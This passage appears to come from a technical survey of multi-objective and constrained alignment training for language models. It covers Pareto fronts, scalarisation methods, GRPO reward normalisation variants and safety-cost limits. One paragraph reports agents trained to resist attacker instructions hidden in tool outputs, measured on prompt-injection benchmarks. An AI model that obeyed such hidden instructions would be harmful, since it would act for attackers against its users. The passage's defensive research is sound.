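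Hollows arise easily when policies must be deterministic, because mixing is then impossible. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) gives an example with a few fixed actions, in which weighted sums miss some of the Pareto-optimal ones. The same problem arises when a program picks one response from a list.

On a flat stretch, a weight does exist, but many policies are optimal for it. If β is 0 in the three-response example, the mixtures of A and B form a straight line, and λ = 1 makes them all equally good. The best policy always gives A at λ = 0.99 and always gives B at λ = 1.01. At exactly λ = 1, the policy that gradient training reaches depends on the starting point and noise.

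A KL penalty bends the line slightly, which makes every mixture reachable in theory. With β = 0.1, the probability of A falls from 90% to 10% as λ goes from 0.78 to 1.22. With β = 0.01, the same change takes place between 0.978 and 1.022. Jiang and colleagues derive the general rule for two rewards and a single prompt. The speed at which the policy's scores move along the front is

(1/β)·√(w² + (1 − w)²)·Var(r₁ − r₂),

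where Var is the variance of the difference between the two rewards over the policy's responses. A small β therefore makes weights hard to tune even when the front has no hollows.

### When weights miss balanced solutions

Hu and colleagues worked out exactly when the front has hollows for a simple linear network that performs k prediction tasks. A shared layer reduces each input to q numbers, called features, and each task makes its prediction from those features. If q is at least k, every task can reach its best result at once, so the front is a single point. If q is smaller, improving one task can worsen another because they share a limited number of features.

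Suppose three tasks share one feature. The best predictions for the tasks have the same size, and each pair has a correlation of −0.25. One possible feature captures 62.5% of the first task, 62.5% of the second and none of the third, for a total of 125%. The best balanced feature captures 35.7% of each task, for a total of 107%. The balanced feature is Pareto-optimal, but equal weights do not select it because its total is lower. No other weights select it either, because the tasks are interchangeable, so if any weights selected it, equal weights would too.

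For q = 1, Hu and colleagues prove that a weighted sum can reach the whole front if reversing the signs of some tasks' predictions can leave no pair negatively correlated. Reversing a sign does not make a task harder, since the task's own layer can reverse it back. Under mild assumptions about the front, the condition is also necessary. They prove a similar result for q = k − 1, using the inverse of the correlation matrix.

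With two tasks, reversing one sign always satisfies the condition, so a weighted sum can reach every optimal trade-off in this model. In the three-task example, no choice of signs to reverse satisfies it. If the signs of the correlations were independent coin flips, the condition would hold half the time for three tasks but only one time in 64 for five.

An experiment on robot data supports the theory. Hu and colleagues chose three torque-prediction tasks that violate the condition and trained networks with 100,000 random sets of task weights. The results clustered around the corners and edges of the front, where the network does well on one or two tasks. Two versions of MGDA, an optimiser that looks for steps improving every task, reached balanced solutions in the middle.

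Their remedy is to choose a network at random for each input, which fills in the hollows in the set of achievable trade-offs. In the three-task example, choosing at random among three features that each ignore one task captures 41.7% of every task on average, more than the balanced feature does. For a language model, this would have the drawbacks that the previous section described for shipping a mixture.

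### Tuned weights in larger networks

Experiments on larger networks suggest the opposite. In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) trained translation models on pairs of tasks, such as English to French and English to Chinese. They varied the share of French examples from 10% to 90%, which is equivalent to changing the weights. They then trained the same models with five specialised optimisers, including MGDA. All the results fell on the front they had already obtained by varying the weights.

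The specialised optimisers adjust the task weights during training, but in most runs these weights hardly changed. The optimisers also slowed training from about 12 steps a second to about 5. Using that extra compute to train a larger model with fixed task weights improved performance on both languages.

Xin and colleagues suspect that many published gains over weighted sums come from poorly tuned baselines. Trying only three learning rates can change the result six or seven times as much as changing the random seed. In translation from English to French and Romanian, with little Romanian data, there was a trade-off between the two languages only on the training data. On test data, one setting with weights of about 0.3 and 0.7 was best for both languages.

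*In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) tested an unweighted sum of the losses, combined with standard methods against overfitting such as early stopping. No specialised optimiser consistently did better than this sum on image classification with up to 40 tasks or on reinforcement learning.

These findings are compatible with the theorem of Hu and colleagues, who say they do not mean to refute the experiments. The theorem is about small linear networks that are short of capacity, while the translation tests used networks of at least 120 million parameters with only two tasks each. The rival optimisers in those tests found nothing better than tuned weights, though better solutions may have existed. For a developer with two or three objectives and a large model, tuning the weights properly is still the sensible first step.

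### Alternatives that can reach into a hollow

One alternative is the constrained problem (a), known in the optimisation literature as the ε-constraint method. With suitable limits, it can reach even policies in a hollow, but enforcing those limits there requires a method such as the augmented Lagrangian.

Tchebycheff scalarisation measures how far a policy falls short of an ideal point z, whose coordinates are at least as high as the best attainable scores. It minimises the largest weighted shortfall:

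minimise max over i of wᵢ(zᵢ − fᵢ(π)).

Any Pareto-optimal policy π* that is below the ideal on every score minimises the largest weighted shortfall for some choice of weights, whatever the shape of the front. With wᵢ = 1/(zᵢ − fᵢ(π*)), the largest weighted shortfall of π* is 1. A policy with a lower value would be better than π* on every score, which is impossible because π* is Pareto-optimal. On the hollow front h = (1 − s)², with an ideal point of (1, 1), equal weights give h = s ≈ 0.38, and weights of 0.4 for helpfulness and 0.6 for safety give h = 0.25 and s = 0.5.

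The argument above shows that this method does not need a convex problem to reach every Pareto-optimal point. Tran, Hoang and colleagues (2023) state that it does in *A Framework for Controllable Pareto Front Learning with Completed Scalarization Functions*. Convexity matters for their method because it lets gradient descent find the minimum reliably.

The maximum makes Tchebycheff scalarisation harder to train. Only the objective with the largest weighted shortfall counts at each training step, so the gradient jumps when a different objective has the largest. Smooth versions replace the maximum with τ·log Σ exp(wᵢ(zᵢ − fᵢ)/τ), which approaches it as τ shrinks. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for resource-allocation policies, found that a smooth version handled hollow fronts better than weighted sums but still struggled when the front was also broken into pieces. Tasks with many steps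 are harder still, because standard reinforcement learning relies on adding up rewards step by step, and this no longer works once a non-linear function combines the totals. *Learning Pareto Set for Multi-Objective Continuous Robot Control* (2024) gives this as a reason for using a weighted sum.

Max-min alignment improves the worst score:

maximise min over i of fᵢ(π).

Max-min optimisation maximises the lowest of several scores, such as scores for different safety requirements or for the satisfaction of different user groups. The scores must share a common scale. The lowest score equals the lowest possible weighted average of all the scores, so max-min is a weighted sum whose weights are chosen to make it as low as possible. When optimising over distributions, the order of the maximisation and minimisation does not matter. Training can therefore search for the weights that minimise the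 best achievable weighted average. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that this best achievable average is a convex function of the weights, which makes the search tractable.

Max-min is also a constrained problem, because it maximises a number t subject to fᵢ(π) ≥ t for every i. It therefore has a duality gap when the front is hollow. On the front above, the best single model scores 0.38 on both objectives, while choosing between the two extreme models by coin flip averages 0.5 on each. In practice, if one requirement is very hard to improve, max-min training concentrates on it and neglects the others.

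### Tracing the front of a language model

The direct way to trace a front is to train a separate model for each set of weights, but evenly spaced weights usually give models that are unevenly spaced along it. In the three-response example with β = 1, raising λ from 0 to 1 lowers the probability of A by 24 percentage points, but raising it from 4 to 5 lowers it by only 2.

SURF (Jiang and colleagues) corrects this for two objectives. It starts with evenly spaced weights and partly trains a model at each one. It then measures the distances between neighbouring models' scores and adjusts the weights to even out those distances. Each model continues training at its new weight, and the process repeats.

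Jiang and colleagues tested SURF on a 0.5-billion-parameter model that summarises Reddit posts, with one reward for quality and another for factual accuracy. They measured hypervolume, the area between the front and a fixed reference point, which grows as the front improves. With evenly spaced weights, the hypervolume was 3.76 and the widest gap between neighbouring points on the front was 5.9 times the narrowest. SURF raised the hypervolume to 4.03 and reduced the ratio to 2.9. This increase in hypervolume is smaller than the standard deviation across test batches, so the better spacing is the main result.

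**MODPO.** Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, replace reinforcement learning with a version of DPO called MODPO. It needs preference pairs for one objective, k, and reward models for the others. For a pair in which annotators preferred y to y′, let

- Δ = β·log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − β·log(π(y′|x)/π_ref(y′|x)), and
- m = the sum of wᵢ(rᵢ(x, y) − rᵢ(x, y′)) over the other objectives.

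The loss is −log σ((Δ − m)/w_k). For the optimal policy, Δ is the difference in weighted total reward between the two responses. Subtracting m leaves objective k's weighted share of that difference, and dividing by w_k gives the difference in r_k, which determines how often annotators prefer y.

Suppose y is one point more helpful than y′ but two points less safe, and both weights are 0.5. Annotators judging helpfulness prefer y 73% of the time. The loss is lowest when (Δ + 1)/0.5 = 1, so Δ = −0.5. Because y′ has the higher weighted total, the model learns to make y less likely relative to y′, even though the helpfulness annotators usually prefer y.

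Zhou and colleagues report that MODPO matches or beats multi-objective reinforcement learning on safety alignment and long-form question answering, using about a third of the compute. MODPO still needs a new training run for each set of weights.

Adding the DPO losses for the different objectives is simpler, but it solves a different problem. If the two responses above were the only ones possible, the best policy would match the average of the two preference probabilities, 73% for helpfulness and 12% for safety. That gives Δ = −0.30, whereas weighting the rewards gives −0.5. If y were ten points less safe than the other response, adding the losses would give Δ = −0.55, while weighting the rewards would give −4.5. Weighted losses therefore limit how much a severe safety problem can count.

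*Rewarded soups* (2023) trains one model per reward and averages their network weights in the desired proportions, which avoids a separate training run for every set of reward weights. With two objectives, two training runs give a model for every trade-off. The paper describes the results as Pareto-optimal, but this is an experimental finding, since an average of two networks does not generally maximise any weighted sum of the rewards.

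*COS-DPO* (Ren, Xiao and colleagues) trains a single model that takes the objective weights as an input. Each training step draws random weights and minimises the corresponding weighted sum of DPO losses. Small networks turn the weights into a mask over eight trainable vectors, which the language model reads before the prompt. After training, the user can choose any weights without retraining.

The user can also change the KL strength after training. Multiplying the KL coefficient β by c corresponds to a policy whose log-probabilities are (1 − 1/c)·log π_ref + (1/c)·log π, up to a constant for each prompt. For c = 2, this is a geometric average of the trained model π and the reference model π_ref.

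Ren and colleagues compared the methods on safety data with two objectives, using 11 sets of weights. Training times are in hours on eight A100 processors.

| Method | Training runs | GPT-2: hypervolume | GPT-2: hours | Alpaca-7B: hypervolume | Alpaca-7B: hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model per set of weights | 11 | 0.177 | 4.2 | 0.1687 | 26.2 |
| Soup of two models | 2 | 0.184 | 0.8 | 0.1427 | 4.8 |
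| COS-DPO | 1 | 0.194 | 0.4 | 0.1689 | 2.4 |

On Alpaca-7B, COS-DPO matches separate training in about an eleventh of the time, while the soup is clearly worse. On GPT-2, the soup beats separate training. This suggests the separate runs were not well optimised, since finding the true optimum for each weight would be unlikely to produce a worse front. The hypervolume here is computed from DPO losses on preference data, so it does not measure whether people would find the responses more helpful or safer.

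Soups, which are made by averaging networks, did much worse than evenly weighted training in Jiang and colleagues' summarisation experiment, with a hypervolume of 0.75 against 3.76. Averaging takes little compute, so a developer can try it first, but should check the intermediate models before relying on them.

### Are real alignment fronts hollow?

*AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) argues that weighted sums fail in high-stakes cases partly because they cannot recover policies in hollow parts of the front. It recommends limits or a strict order of priority for requirements that should not be traded away. The general theorem does not show that language models' fronts have hollow parts, but the recommendation can be justified without them.

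Theory gives some reason to expect hollows in the front to be shallow. The KL-penalised front has no hollows in distribution space, so any hollow must come from limits on what the network can represent. For a given set of constraint limits, the hollow's depth is at most the duality gap, which is small if the network can closely approximate the policies that the problem requires.

Experiments offer only indirect evidence about hollows in the front. *Metanetworks as Regulatory Operators* (2025) compared weighted sums with a method that makes no convexity assumption for reducing bias in predictions from census data. The two fronts looked similar, but the task did not involve a language model. In SURF's summarisation experiment, a large hollow would have left one wide gap between neighbouring models however the weights were adjusted. The gaps became more even, which is weak evidence against one.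 However, the ratio of widest to narrowest gap had a standard deviation of 5.35, larger than its average, and Jiang and colleagues were not testing for hollows.

A developer could test directly for a hollow in the front. After tracing the front by varying the weights, they would find the widest gap and use an augmented Lagrangian to train models with limits set inside it. If the best of these models scored below the straight line between the models on either side of the gap, the front would appear to be hollow there. Poor training would give the same result, so the developer would need several runs with different training settings for each limit.

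## What happens to the weights inside the training update

Tracing a front by varying the weights assumes that training uses the weights the developer chose. Many training programs rescale the rewards before each update, which can change how much each objective counts. GRPO rescales them separately for each prompt. With several rewards, the outcome depends on whether the program rescales them before or after adding them.

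### GRPO with several rewards

For each prompt, GRPO takes four steps:

1. The model writes a group of responses, typically between 4 and 16.
2. The scorers rate each response, and the program adds the weighted scores to get a total.
3. The program subtracts the group's average total from each response's total and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, or spread. This gives the response's advantage.
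4. The update makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable, in proportion to the advantage.

Within a group, all totals have the same divisor, so the weights keep the ratio the developer set. But the divisor differs between prompts, so GRPO changes how much each prompt counts. Suppose a reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the model succeeds with probability p. In a large group the divisor is the standard deviation, √(p(1 − p)), so the prompt's success rate counts 1/√(p(1 − p)) times as much as in a plain average. This factor is 2 when p is 50% and about 10 when p is 1% or 99%. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) does the same calculation for the logarithm of the success rate and gets √(p/(1 − p)), which is larger for easier prompts.

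The scale of the scores also matters, because a reward influences the total in proportion to its weight times its spread. Equal weights therefore do not give equal influence. *MO-GRPO* (2025) found that GRPO tends to ignore rewards that vary little. In machine translation, for example, GRPO improved readability but neglected consistency with the source. In *Two is better than one*, Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) trained a model with one reward for its own confidence and another for agreement between its answers. When they added these rewards before normalising, the confidence reward dominated the gradient by roughly a factor of ten.

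Another problem is that meeting two requirements can produce no stronger a training signal than meeting one (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026, *GDPO*). Suppose there are two yes/no requirements and two responses per group. In one group, the first response meets neither requirement and the second meets one, so the totals are 0 and 1. In another group, the first response again meets neither and the second meets both, so the totals are 0 and 2. The spreads are 0.71 and 1.41, so the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71 in both groups.

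This happens only between groups. If a single group has totals of 0, 1 and 2, the advantages are −1, 0 and 1, and the response that meets both requirements gets the most credit.

### GDPO: normalising each reward first

GDPO, which NVIDIA researchers published in January 2026, instead subtracts the average and divides by the spread for each reward separately, and only then adds the results using the developer's weights. In the example, the totals (0, 1) now give advantages of −0.71 and 0.71, while (0, 2) gives −1.41 and 1.41. GDPO then normalises the sums across the whole batch so that adding more rewards does not make the updates larger. *MO-GRPO* had already proposed normalising each objective separately.

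With GDPO, the gap between meeting and missing a yes/no requirement is 1/√(p(1 − p)), where p is now the share of the group that meets it. The gap is 2 if half the responses meet the requirement and 4.1 if one in 16 does. Rare successes and rare failures therefore count more, and the ratio between the gaps for two requirements changes from prompt to prompt.

Liu and colleagues describe GRPO's behaviour as a loss of information. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to continuous rewards for image captions and proves that GRPO cannot distinguish responses with the same total reward. But a weighted sum is meant to rate such responses equally. GDPO optimises a different objective, so experiments have to show whether that objective is better.

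One of the examples in favour of GDPO is also wrong. Liu and colleagues consider three responses that each meet exactly one of two requirements, and state that GDPO gives them non-zero advantages. Because each response meets one requirement and misses the other, its two normalised scores are exact opposites and sum to zero if the weights are equal.

In the main experiment, the model had to solve competition mathematics problems in at most 4,000 tokens. An answer earned 1 point for being correct and 1 point for staying within the limit. The table shows accuracy on AIME, a hard mathematics competition, with the share of answers over the limit in brackets.

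| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% (91.5%) | 23.1% (10.8%) | 29.4% (6.5%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% (85.6%) | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.1% (0.2%) |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% (71.3%) | 54.6% (2.5%) | 56.9% (0.1%) |

Across three models and five benchmarks, GDPO produced fewer overlong answers than GRPO in all 15 comparisons. It was more accurate in 10 and less accurate in four. With the smallest model, GRPO's accuracy during training started to fall after about 400 steps, while GDPO's kept rising.

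Liu and colleagues also trained models to call software tools, with a correctness reward between −3 and 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. Averaged over five runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GDPO reached 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct formatting, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. When they removed GRPO's division by the spread, accuracy was similar but the model never learned the format. The format reward's range was only a sixth of the correctness reward's, so it probably needed a larger weight.

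Results from other teams are mixed. In the code-generation tests in *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026), GDPO and GRPO differed on average by no more than 0.2 percentage points at three model sizes, and GDPO led by 1.6 points at the fourth.

Normalising each reward does not make the weights easy to use, either. For the 7-billion-parameter model, Liu and colleagues reduced the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 and 0.5, but the share of overlong AIME answers changed by at most 1.3 percentage points. Only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. Length was so much easier to learn than correctness that the model met the length limit almost regardless of the weight. Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better than lowering its weight. With GDPO, this raised accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, while overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%.

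### CorrGRPO: changing the divisor

Hu and colleagues keep the weighted total and replace only its divisor. The variance of a sum equals the sum of all the variances and covariances of its parts. A reward with a large spread therefore dominates GRPO's divisor. In their example with three rewards, one accounts for 91% of the variance of the total. CorrGRPO, from September 2026, uses correlations instead:

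advantage = (total − average total)/(√(sum of all pairwise correlations) + ε),

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The sum includes each reward's correlation with itself, which is 1, or 0 if the reward does not vary within the group. For two rewards with correlation ρ, the divisor is about √(2 + 2ρ). It is 2 when the rewards always agree and 1.4 when they are unrelated, so prompts on which the rewards conflict get larger updates.

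CorrGRPO does not solve the problem that GDPO addresses. It gives advantages of ±0.5 both for totals of 0 and 1, where only one reward varies and the divisor is 1, and for totals of 0 and 2, where the divisor is 2. Hu and colleagues prove that CorrGRPO changes only the size of each prompt's reward gradient compared with GRPO, not its direction. Any improvement must therefore come from weighting prompts differently or from changing the overall size of the updates, including relative to the KL penalty.

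The formula is also risky when rewards conflict completely. Suppose two of four responses are helpful but unsafe, the other two are safe but unhelpful, and safety has half the weight of helpfulness. The totals are 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5. The correlations add up to zero, so the program divides 0.25 by ε and gets a very large advantage unless it applies a cap. Equal weights would avoid the problem by making the totals identical, but weights are normally unequal because the Lagrange multiplier changes.

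In the safety experiments, which used equal weights, Hu and colleagues trained software agents to complete tasks while resisting instructions that an attacker had hidden in tool outputs. On Agent Security Bench, a score combining task success and resistance rose from 14.9% with GRPO to 18.1% with CorrGRPO for a model with 3 billion parameters, from 31.4% to 47.9% for one with 7 billion and from 57.4% to 58.6% for one with 8 billion. On another benchmark, InjecAgent, attacks on the 7-billion-parameter model succeeded 13.5% of the time with GRPO and 6.2% with CorrGRPO. On code generation, CorrGRPO beat GRPO by 0.8 to 4.2 percentage points on average. Because CorrGRPO only rescales each prompt's gradient, these gains suggest that the weighting of prompts deserves as much attention as the weighting of rewards.

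### What normalisation does to a Lagrange multiplier

In Lagrangian training, the total is r − λc, and λ rises or falls with the average cost. For one prompt, let g_r and g_c be the gradients of the average reward and the average cost, and let σ_r, σ_c and σ_s be the spreads of the reward, the cost and the total within the group. Leaving out the KL penalty, the two orders give

- after adding: (g_r − λg_c)/σ_s, and
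- before adding: g_r/σ_r − λg_c/σ_c.

Normalising after adding the reward and cost keeps the ratio between them at λ on every prompt, but it also weights each prompt by 1/σ_s. The KL penalty is outside the division, so each prompt is in effect trained with a KL strength of βσ_s instead of β.

This weighting can weaken the effect of λ. Suppose λ is 9 and every response in a prompt's group gets the same penalty. The total then varies only because of the reward, and dividing by the total's spread gives the reward the same strength as if λ were 0. Such groups are common when violations are rare. If 2% of responses break a yes/no rule, 92% of groups of four contain no violation. Raising λ should make these groups count less relative to groups that contain a violation, but it leaves their training signal unchanged.

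Normalising before adding avoids this, but the effective weight on the cost for each prompt becomes λσ_r/σ_c. Suppose λ is 1 and the reward has a spread of 1 on two prompts, while the cost has a spread of 0.1 on the first and 0.5 on the second. Training then gives up 10 units of reward to reduce the cost by one unit on the first prompt, but only 2 on the second. Allowing slightly more cost on the first and slightly less on the second would increase the reward at the same average cost. The model can still meet its cost limit, because the average cost determines λ, but it does not reach the highest reward the limit allows. λ is also no longer a shadow price, so a developer cannot use a multiplier from the one-shot method of Huang and colleagues in such a run.

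For yes/no costs, the distortion depends on the size of the group. If the model breaks a rule 1% of the time on one prompt and 50% of the time on another, the cost counts 5 times as much on the first prompt in very large groups, 1.9 times as much in groups of 16, and only 1.07 times as much in groups of four. Any group of four containing both outcomes has a standard deviation of either 0.43 or 0.50, so the divisor is almost constant. Small groups therefore largely preserve the weight on a yes/no cost, but not in general the weight on a graded cost.

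In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) compared normalising the terms before and after adding them in Lagrangian training, and they recommend normalising first. They argue that if the program normalises after adding, changing one multiplier also changes the relative weights of the reward and the other constraints. Their formula contradicts this for a single prompt, because it divides all the terms by the same number. The relative weights change only when the program averages over prompts. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that normalising first does not preserve the original Lagrangian.

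Their experiments still support it. They trained language models on grade-school mathematics, rewarding short answers and setting limits on wrong answers and two kinds of invalid output. The table shows the share of correct answers, with the average length in tokens in brackets. It also includes PPO with a Lagrange multiplier for comparison.

| Parameters | Normalised after adding | Normalised before adding | PPO with multiplier |
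|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 64.0% (247) | 71.2% (293) | 60.4% (347) |
| 3 billion | 75.1% (335) | 80.2% (350) | 64.2% (753) |
| 7 billion | 73.1% (120) | 88.7% (257) | 89.1% (328) |

Normalising after adding gave shorter but less accurate answers at every size, probably because of groups with equal costs. A group whose answers are all correct or all wrong trains the model at full strength to be brief, whatever the multiplier.

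In a grid world where an agent had to avoid lava and a low battery, the error was in the opposite direction. Normalising after adding the reward and costs kept violations near zero, even though the limit was 1% and the multipliers were small. If every attempt in a group reaches the goal, or none does, only the costs vary, so normalising scales them to full strength regardless of their multipliers.

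Girgis and colleagues also trained a vision-language model to plan driving routes, with a target of 99% compliance with three safety rules. Normalising first raised compliance with the rule on staying within the drivable area from 88.7% to 92.8%, still short of the target.

Dividing each score by a fixed number would avoid both problems. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) estimates one average and one spread for each reward and then freezes them, mainly to keep training stable. A fixed divisor only changes the units of the cost, so λ still sets how much reward offsets one unit of cost, except where the method caps extreme scores. However, prompts with widely varying scores would produce larger updates, so the developer might need a smaller learning rate.

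Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026), in *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control*, suggest two other safeguards, which they tested on a hybrid vehicle's powertrain. The battery had to finish a 3,605-step trip near a target charge. The first safeguard is a lower bound on the divisor, which keeps tiny differences in a nearly uniform group from becoming large advantages. The second is another penalty for violations, added after the division so that its strength does not depend on the group's spread. If this penalty is large enough, runs that miss the target always have a lower average advantage than those that meet it. The method sustained an average feasibility rate of 75.4%, against 27.4% for PPO with a multiplier. The PPO version also had to learn to predict long-term returns, so normalisation does not explain the whole difference.

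### Separate policies for separate rewards

In *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) object to all these methods, including GDPO. No matter how the methods normalise the rewards, they combine them before the update, so conflicting gradients still interfere with one another in the same parameters. Liang, Zhong and colleagues argue that the resulting compromise serves every objective poorly.

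Some cancellation between gradients is unavoidable. At the best policy for a weighted sum of objectives, the weighted gradients add up to zero by definition, even though each objective could still improve at the expense of the others. Conflicting gradients alone therefore do not indicate poor training.

PRISM trains one positive policy for each reward and a single negative policy on responses that fail any of the objectives. To choose the next token, it adds the positive policies' logits (the scores that a network turns into probabilities) with weights α₁, …, α_N and subtracts the negative policy's logits with weight γ. The sum of the α weights minus γ must equal 1. This rule follows from the closed form for the KL-penalised optimum, whose exponential splits into one factor per reward. The operator can change the weights without retraining.

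All the policies share one network, and a short trainable prefix selects which policy the network applies. The computation for each token grows with the number of policies. The company's assistant, with helpfulness and four costs, would need six policies.

PRISM's lead on helpfulness and safety is small. With a 3-billion-parameter model, it scored 3.17 for helpfulness on the Alpaca test set and 3.65 for harmlessness, compared with 3.03 and 3.49 for ordinary GRPO. GDPO scored slightly below GRPO on both. PRISM's lead on science questions looks much larger, at 62.7 overall against 45.0 for the best alternative on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but much of this came from correct formatting. Liang and colleagues report a lead of 8.0 points for another model of that size, but one of the PRISM averages in that comparison is higher than the true average of its three numbers. Correcting it reduces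 the lead to 2.6 points.

The results do not establish that interference was the cause. Every positive policy updates the shared network, so their gradients can still conflict there. When Liang and colleagues replaced the separate positive policies with a single one, tool-call accuracy fell only from 53.5% to 52.6%. Being able to adjust the weights after training is a stronger reason to use PRISM.

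### Changing conflicting gradients

A program can also compute a separate gradient for each objective and adjust the gradients before combining them. Suppose a network has two parameters, with a helpfulness gradient of (3, 0) and a safety gradient of (−1, 1). For a small step, each objective changes in proportion to the dot product of its gradient and the direction of the step.

**MGDA** takes the shortest vector among all weighted averages of the gradients. Here the weights are 0.29 for helpfulness and 0.71 for safety.

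*Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) introduced **PCGrad**, which checks whether the dot product of two gradients is negative. If it is, PCGrad removes from each gradient the part that points against the other, then adds the results. In this example, the removal turns (3, 0) into (1.5, 1.5) and (−1, 1) into (0, 1).

| Method | Direction | Change in helpfulness | Change in safety |
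|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (2, 1) | +6.0 | −1.0 |
| MGDA | (0.18, 0.71) | +0.53 | +0.53 |
| PCGrad | (1.5, 2.5) | +4.5 | +1.0 |

The plain sum makes the model less safe, while MGDA and PCGrad improve both objectives. They lose this advantage once no step can improve both. If the gradients become (3, 0) and (−1, 0), the plain sum still moves towards helpfulness, but MGDA and PCGrad both give an update of zero, so training stops. This can happen anywhere on the Pareto front, so the final trade-off depends on where training started and the path it took, not on weights the developer chose.

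For Lagrangian training this is a serious drawback. Suppose the model is on the front but still gives dangerous help too often. Meeting the limit requires giving up some helpfulness, which neither method allows. Scaling the safety gradient by a larger λ makes no difference, because the two gradients still point in opposite directions. λ would keep rising while the model stayed where it was. In a real network, noise in the gradients would probably move the model a little, but not reliably towards the limit.

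*MOA* (2025), a method for role-playing agents, addresses conflicts between responses rather than between gradients. It keeps the largest subset of each group of responses in which the rewards do not conflict, and sets the advantage of the other responses to zero. This makes the training signal less noisy but discards responses that contain information about the trade-off between rewards.

Adjusting gradients also takes more memory than adding rewards, because the program has to store a separate gradient for each objective.

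In the larger networks in the previous section, specialised optimisers did not reliably beat simple sums. For language models, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* on MGDA and report better helpfulness and harmlessness than competing methods on Mistral-7B. Until adjusting the gradients is shown to beat a full sweep over the weights, a developer with firm limits has a further reason to prefer a tuned sum, because changing λ changes its trade-off.

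## Requirements that must hold on every example

A multiplier on an average cost responds only to the average, however the training program normalises its rewards or adjusts its gradients. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two prompts. The model's response to the first has a cost of −10, and its response to the second has a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of 0 even though the second response is unsafe. Peng and colleagues call this safety compensation, because the surplus safety of one response offsets the harm in another.

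Lagrangian training does not correct unsafe responses once the average cost is below the limit. Peng and colleagues tested this on prompts for which Alpaca-7B already had an average cost below zero, although nearly half its responses were unsafe. Over five training runs, Safe RLHF left about a third of the responses in each batch of 128 unsafe, while their own method left only a few.

A stricter limit can cap either the average cost of the responses to each prompt or the cost of every response. The methods below differ in which of these limits they enforce and how many exceptions they allow.

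### Counting only positive costs

Peng and colleagues' Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO) applies the limit to each response. It replaces each cost c with max(0, c), so a very safe response counts as 0 and cannot offset an unsafe one. In the two-prompt case, the average of the rectified costs is 2.5. Pandit and colleagues' fixed penalty averages the costs before taking the maximum, which gives max(0, −2.5) = 0.

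The equivalence result of Peng and colleagues has a short proof. An average of numbers that are never negative is zero only if all of them are zero. "Every response has a cost of at most 0" is therefore the same requirement as E[max(0, c)] = 0. Now consider

E[r] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref) − λ·E[max(0, c)]

and let an adversary choose λ ≥ 0 after seeing the policy. If the policy ever gives an unsafe response, the adversary can make the value as low as it likes. If not, the last term is zero for every λ. The best policy against this adversary is therefore the best policy that is always safe.

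The result does not give a finite λ that is large enough. No policy can bring E[max(0, c)] below zero, so strict feasibility fails and the usual guarantees for multipliers do not apply. Peng and colleagues acknowledge this and call λ a penalty instead of a Lagrange multiplier. λ rises by a step size times the average rectified cost and never falls. They cap it at 15 for Alpaca-7B and at 80 for Llama3.2-3B, so a run that reaches the cap continues with a fixed penalty. A real language model also cannot meet the requirement, because it gives every string of tokens some probability and some of those strings are unsafe.

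RePO splits each training batch by cost. For responses with a cost of at most 0, the update uses only the reward. For the others, it uses the same weighted average of reward and cost as Safe RLHF.

This split only approximates the gradient of the rectified objective. PPO uses a response's advantage, which here is its cost minus the cost that a second network predicts for that prompt. Suppose three equally likely responses to a prompt have costs of 20, 2 and −1, so the predicted cost is their mean, 7. The cost term makes the unsafe response with a cost of 2 more probable, because its cost is lower than predicted. RePO omits the cost term for the safe response. The exact gradient would increase the safe response's probability the most.

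RePO nevertheless did well in experiments where Peng and colleagues compared it with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, the stepwise method of Wachi and colleagues.

| Starting model | Method | Change in helpfulness | Average cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | none | – | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
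| Alpaca-7B | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | none | – | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama3.2-3B | SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

A low average cost does not guarantee that every response is safe. The Safe RLHF model based on Alpaca-7B has an average cost far below zero, yet the same cost model classifies more than 9% of its responses as unsafe.

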